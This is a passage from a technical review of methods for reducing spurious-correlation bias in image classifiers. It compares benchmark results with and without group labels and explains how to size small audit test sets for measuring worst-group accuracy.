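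The choice of split probably matters little. Each split has about 20,000 images, of which roughly 170 should show blond men. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 170 images is below 4 points, and blond men count for a quarter of unbiased accuracy, so chance moves the average by about one point. Longer training would probably lower accuracy on small groups. The weight decay is therefore the most likely cause, but neither team varied one setting at a time.

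A method's apparent gain depends on the baseline. LfF and the last-layer version both reached about 84%, but LfF gained 14 points over the ordinary network in the first test, while the last-layer version gained 4.5 in the second. U-EnD, the clustering method of Barbano and colleagues, reached 84.39%, which is 14 points above the baseline they copied but only 4 above the rival's baseline.

Researchers still often copy baseline results from earlier papers. Zhao and colleagues did so wherever they could, while running their own method on a vision transformer. Readers can easily mistake gains from a stronger network for gains from a better debiasing method. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* (2023) and found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

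### Group labels used for tuning

Supervision can also enter through the choice of settings. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters for Just Train Twice (JTT), LfF and CVaR training, none of which uses group labels to train the network. They chose the settings once by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, which requires group labels, and once by average accuracy, which doesn't. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data, in per cent.

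| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR training | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

JTT loses half of its worst-group accuracy on CelebA when it is tuned without group labels. All six results from tuning without these labels are below the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison is a little unfair, since Liu and colleagues tuned the ordinary network with group labels. They found that tuning for average accuracy typically leads to longer training and weaker regularisation, and reweighting methods need to avoid both.

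Later papers can omit this condition. For example, the results table in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) appears to list JTT's 81.1% among results obtained without bias labels in training or validation.

Tuning takes few labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth, JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA it reached 82.2% with 993 images, which would contain only eight or nine blond men. (The paper's caption places the drop on CelebA, but it appears in the Waterbirds results.) A result that depends on so few people could be partly luck, but a developer who can label a thousand faces should do so before giving up on group labels.

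Developers without attribute labels can still choose models by a better criterion than average accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules with an ideal rule that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost.

| Rule for choosing the model | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
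| Highest accuracy in the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest average accuracy over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

The first rule needs only task labels, and *Change is Hard* concludes from it that validation attributes may be unnecessary. This advice is useful but probably too optimistic about gender bias. Blond men make up 5.7% of blond people in CelebA, so raising their accuracy from 40% to 80% raises the blond class's accuracy by only 2.3 points. The rule mainly favours models that treat the classes evenly, so it works when the worst group belongs to a neglected class, as blond men do, but could easily miss a bias that affects both classes equally.

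With this rule and no attribute labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 48.3% in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, compared with the 81.1% its inventors reached with labelled validation data.

*Just Mix Once* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. Its method interpolates between groups that it infers and, when tuned using only average accuracy, performed only about 5% worse than a fully tuned JTT. But this preliminary test used a single set of bird photographs and didn't measure how much group labels would have improved the method.

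### Class balancing as a competitor

Yang and colleagues' ranking in *Change is Hard* is more trustworthy than most because they proposed no method of their own. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one with the highest worst-class accuracy, and retrained the model with those settings using three random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when no attribute labels were available for training or validation.

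| Method | What it does in this setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Minimises the average loss | 69.1 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| LfF | Reweights by relative difficulty | 75.0 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| CVaR training | Concentrates on the highest losses | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| JTT | Repeats misclassified examples | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.1 |
| Resampling | Draws each class equally often | 70.0 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
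| Group DRO | Treats each class as a group | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| CRT | Retrains the last layer on balanced classes | 76.3 | 69.6 | 66.1 |
| DFR | Also retrains the last layer on balanced classes | 89.0 | 73.7 | 66.2 |

The three methods designed to find neglected examples gained 0.2 points on average or did worse than no treatment, while balancing the task classes gained more than four points. This is the most damaging result for unsupervised debiasing, because developers always have the class labels and can balance the classes in a few lines of code. A new method should have to beat class balancing, but many papers compare their methods only with an ordinary network.

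Results varied widely between datasets. CheXpert alone accounts for 44% of CRT's average gain, and CRT did slightly worse than ordinary training on three of the twelve datasets. DFR, which scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, may have had access to unbiased data that the other methods lacked. Its inventors recommend retraining on held-out data, and if it was retrained here on the standard Waterbirds validation split, it learned from data in which birds and backgrounds are unrelated.

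The benchmark doesn't show how clustering methods or methods published after 2022 compare with supervised ones, because it includes neither. Sixteen random draws may also be too few to tune a method like JTT, which has two more settings than an ordinary network.

Yang and colleagues also balanced the training of the encoder and of the last layer separately. On datasets with a spurious correlation, balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the encoder's training lowered it by 0.3 points. On datasets where some attribute values are rare but not tied to a class, balancing the encoder's training raised it by 1.1 points, while balancing the last layer gave no gain. Neither helped with attribute values missing from the training data. So for spurious correlations, which most debiasing papers study, a representation learned without balancing already seems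 to contain the information needed for classification.

### True and guessed labels on the same networks

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) comes closest to directly testing how much worse correction methods perform without true group labels. Delzer and Bender applied each method to the same biased networks, once with true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which infers groups from pixel maps.

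The test conditions were deliberately hard. Most of the datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the bias attribute matched the class in 98% of the images in at least one class. That left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The datasets were synthetic squares, CelebA smiles with an added watermark, CelebA hair colour with gender, tissue images with a colour cast (Camelyon17), and a medical set called Follicles, in which follicle size correlates with the diagnosis. All but Follicles came in two versions with different group sizes, for nine versions in total.

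SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of hair colour and gender, where an unsupervised method would be most relevant to fairness. The next table shows unbiased accuracy averaged over the other five. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate the direction of the bias attribute in the network's features. P-ClArC then projects that direction out of the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it.

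| Method | True labels (%) | SpRAy labels (%) | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7 | 63.7 | |
| DFR | 69.6 | 65.7 | 34% |
| Group DRO | 71.0 | 70.2 | 90% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6 | 74.3 | 77% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 | 75.8 | 78% |

Three of the four methods keep, on average, more than three quarters of their benefit with guessed labels. That is better than one might expect, given that SpRAy's accuracy for minority groups was as low as 20%. But the average covers only cases in which Delzer and Bender considered the labels good enough to use. A developer without true labels might use a bad clustering without recognising it.

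The averages also hide failures. On one version of the tissue images, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% with true labels but 38.6% with guessed ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. In a few other cases guessed labels did better than true ones, which is a sign of noise. When a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes unbiased accuracy by 12.5 points, so these scores are a very unreliable basis for choosing a model.

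True labels also don't make up for missing examples. On the two hair-colour versions, Group DRO with true labels raised unbiased accuracy by only 0.3 and 1.0 points. In one version, the network had only eight blond men to learn from. Delzer and Bender add that their setup may have disadvantaged both DFR, which had to reuse training images, and Group DRO, which started from an already biased network.

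Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no group labels, performed best overall. It averaged 85.0% on the same five versions and was the only method to improve hair-colour recognition substantially, from 76.2% to 87.2% in one version. CFKD uses a diffusion model to change each image slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed. If it hasn't, the network reacted to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

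The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in the experiments it was a network trained on data with equally large groups, so CFKD relied indirectly on a kind of data that the other methods didn't have. Four altered versions of each of 1,000 images also require 4,000 judgements, while labelling the bias attribute directly would take 1,000. But nobody has to name the bias, and the method creates new examples of the rare groups. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so this part of the comparison isn't independent.

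### Medical and tabular data

Four of the datasets in *Change is Hard* are medical, and three of these contain chest X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the task is to detect any abnormality. CXRMultisite has very uneven groups, the smallest with 0.2% of the images. The fourth, MIMICNotes, contains clinical notes from which a model predicts whether the patient dies. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, again without attribute labels.

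| Method | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | CXRMultisite | MIMICNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 41.7 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| LfF | 62.2 | 13.7 | 50.1 | 84.0 |
| JTT | 64.9 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 83.8 |
| Resampling by class | 67.5 | 74.3 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| CRT | 68.1 | 74.6 | 61.8 | 83.4 |

Gains range from none to more than 30 points, and they are larger where the numbers of healthy and ill patients are more unequal. On MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the four datasets without a marked class imbalance, no method in the benchmark beat ordinary training by more than 0.1 points. On CheXpert, almost all of the gain came from class balancing. CHORD, the method of Li and colleagues, reached 71.43% on CheXpert, while plain resampling by class reached 74.3% in this benchmark. That comparison makes CHORD's gain of 40 points over an ordinary network look much less impressive, though the two papers may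 have prepared the data differently.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and it matters in medicine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model correctly flags 25 of them and wrongly flags 24 healthy patients. Another correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 190. The second model has higher accuracy among the ill (80% rather than 50%) but lower precision (17% rather than 51%). Whether it is better overall depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a needless follow-up, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

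The Follicles images provide a small test in which the bias was not strengthened artificially. The uncorrected network had an unbiased accuracy of 72.5%. The four methods that use labels reached 76.6% to 82.7% with true labels and 68.8% to 78.3% with labels guessed by SpRAy. With the guessed labels, one of the four, RR-ClArC, did worse than the uncorrected network.

Neither benchmark includes tabular data, so the evidence on income and similar records comes largely from tests by the methods' own developers. The gains in those tests are modest. Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial reweighting changed the lowest AUC in any protected group by less than 0.02 in either direction, and Chai and Wang's self-supervised method reduced the equalized-odds gap by less than half as much as a supervised method did. There is even less evidence on credit decisions, which motivate much of this research.

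### Gaps in the evidence

Half of the datasets in *Change is Hard* and all of Delzer and Bender's have a single bias attribute with two values. Delzer and Bender split even watermark opacity and background brightness into two values at the midpoint. Real people, however, belong to many groups at once. A network may also rely on something other than the attribute that a benchmark records. Li and colleagues point out that architecture and even random initialisation can affect which shortcut a network tends to learn, so removing the recorded attribute doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone.

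Supervised methods can lose their advantage when a test involves several attributes. When Seo and colleagues repeated their test with gender and seven further attributes on blurry photographs, their clustering method averaged 88.44% unbiased accuracy, while Group DRO, given the right labels, averaged 82.69%. When the groups combined gender with heavy makeup, Group DRO scored 72.17%, below the ordinary network's 75.37%. A test with one binary attribute favours a supervised method because the method is given labels for the exact attribute being tested.

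These comparisons almost never measure leakage. Yang and colleagues report accuracy, precision, calibration and several related measures, but not how well a probe recovers the attribute from the representation. This omission affects the ranking, because CRT and DFR, which lead the benchmark, retrain only the last layer. The encoder's representation doesn't change, so any probe would recover gender from it as easily as before. These methods may be the best choice for an accurate classifier, but they do nothing to make the representation unbiased and safe for others to reuse.

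The supervised version of BISE, in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, penalizes leakage during training, measured by how much an extra classifier can learn about the bias attribute. The extra classifier would have to be perfect for this measure to be an upper limit on the bias information the task classifier can use. It is a single linear layer, so a more flexible probe could find more. The extra classifier is also trained on true bias labels, which an unsupervised method wouldn't have.

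The third gap is the hardest to close because researchers can measure success only on datasets with attribute labels. They therefore test unsupervised methods on biases that somebody has already named and recorded, and these tests cannot directly show whether the methods would correct a bias nobody has thought of. The closest substitute is to hide a known attribute from everyone who trains and tunes the models and reveal it only for the final test.

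### What a small audited test set can do

A developer who can't label the training data may still be able to label a few hundred test examples. Suppose an audit finds 50 people from one group and the model is right about 40 of them. Its measured accuracy $A$ is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}\approx 0.057.$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 11 points on either side of the estimate. The table uses Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small groups.

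| People in the group | Measured accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 250 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| 700 | 80% | 77% to 83% |

Fifty people are enough to reveal a serious failure, but too few to rank good methods. If the model were right about only 20 of them, the interval would run from 28% to 54%, well below 80%. On blond hair, the clustering method of Seo and colleagues and Group DRO differ by 5 points in worst-group accuracy, but the uncertainty in such a difference is about 14 points either way when it is measured on two separate samples of 50. Published tests can use even smaller groups. Seo and colleagues set their minimum at ten test images per group.

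Testing two models on the same people makes it easier to tell whether one is better. Suppose the first is right about 35 of 50 people, and the second corrects eight of its errors but makes one new one, raising accuracy from 70% to 84%. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would occur in about 4% of such tests. With two separate groups of 50, the same rise could easily be due to chance.

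Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and an audit tests 50 people from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 74% on average. With sixteen groups, it will be about 70%. An auditor should report every group's accuracy with its uncertainty interval, and confirm a suspicious result on new people before treating it as a bias.

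An auditor can have to check many more than 50 images to find 50 members of a rare group. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so a random sample would need about 5,900 photographs to contain 50 of them. An auditor who first uses the task labels to select blond people would need to check only about 875, but must still sample randomly within each class. If the auditor includes only people who chose to disclose their gender or race, the interval describes only those people. A larger sample would not correct for how they differ from everyone else.

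A test of a model is biased if it includes the people whose data were used to choose the model's settings. A developer with 100 labelled members of a group could therefore use 50 for tuning and keep the other 50 for the final audit. JTT's worst-group accuracy falls so much without labelled validation data that the 50 used for tuning may well be the more useful half.
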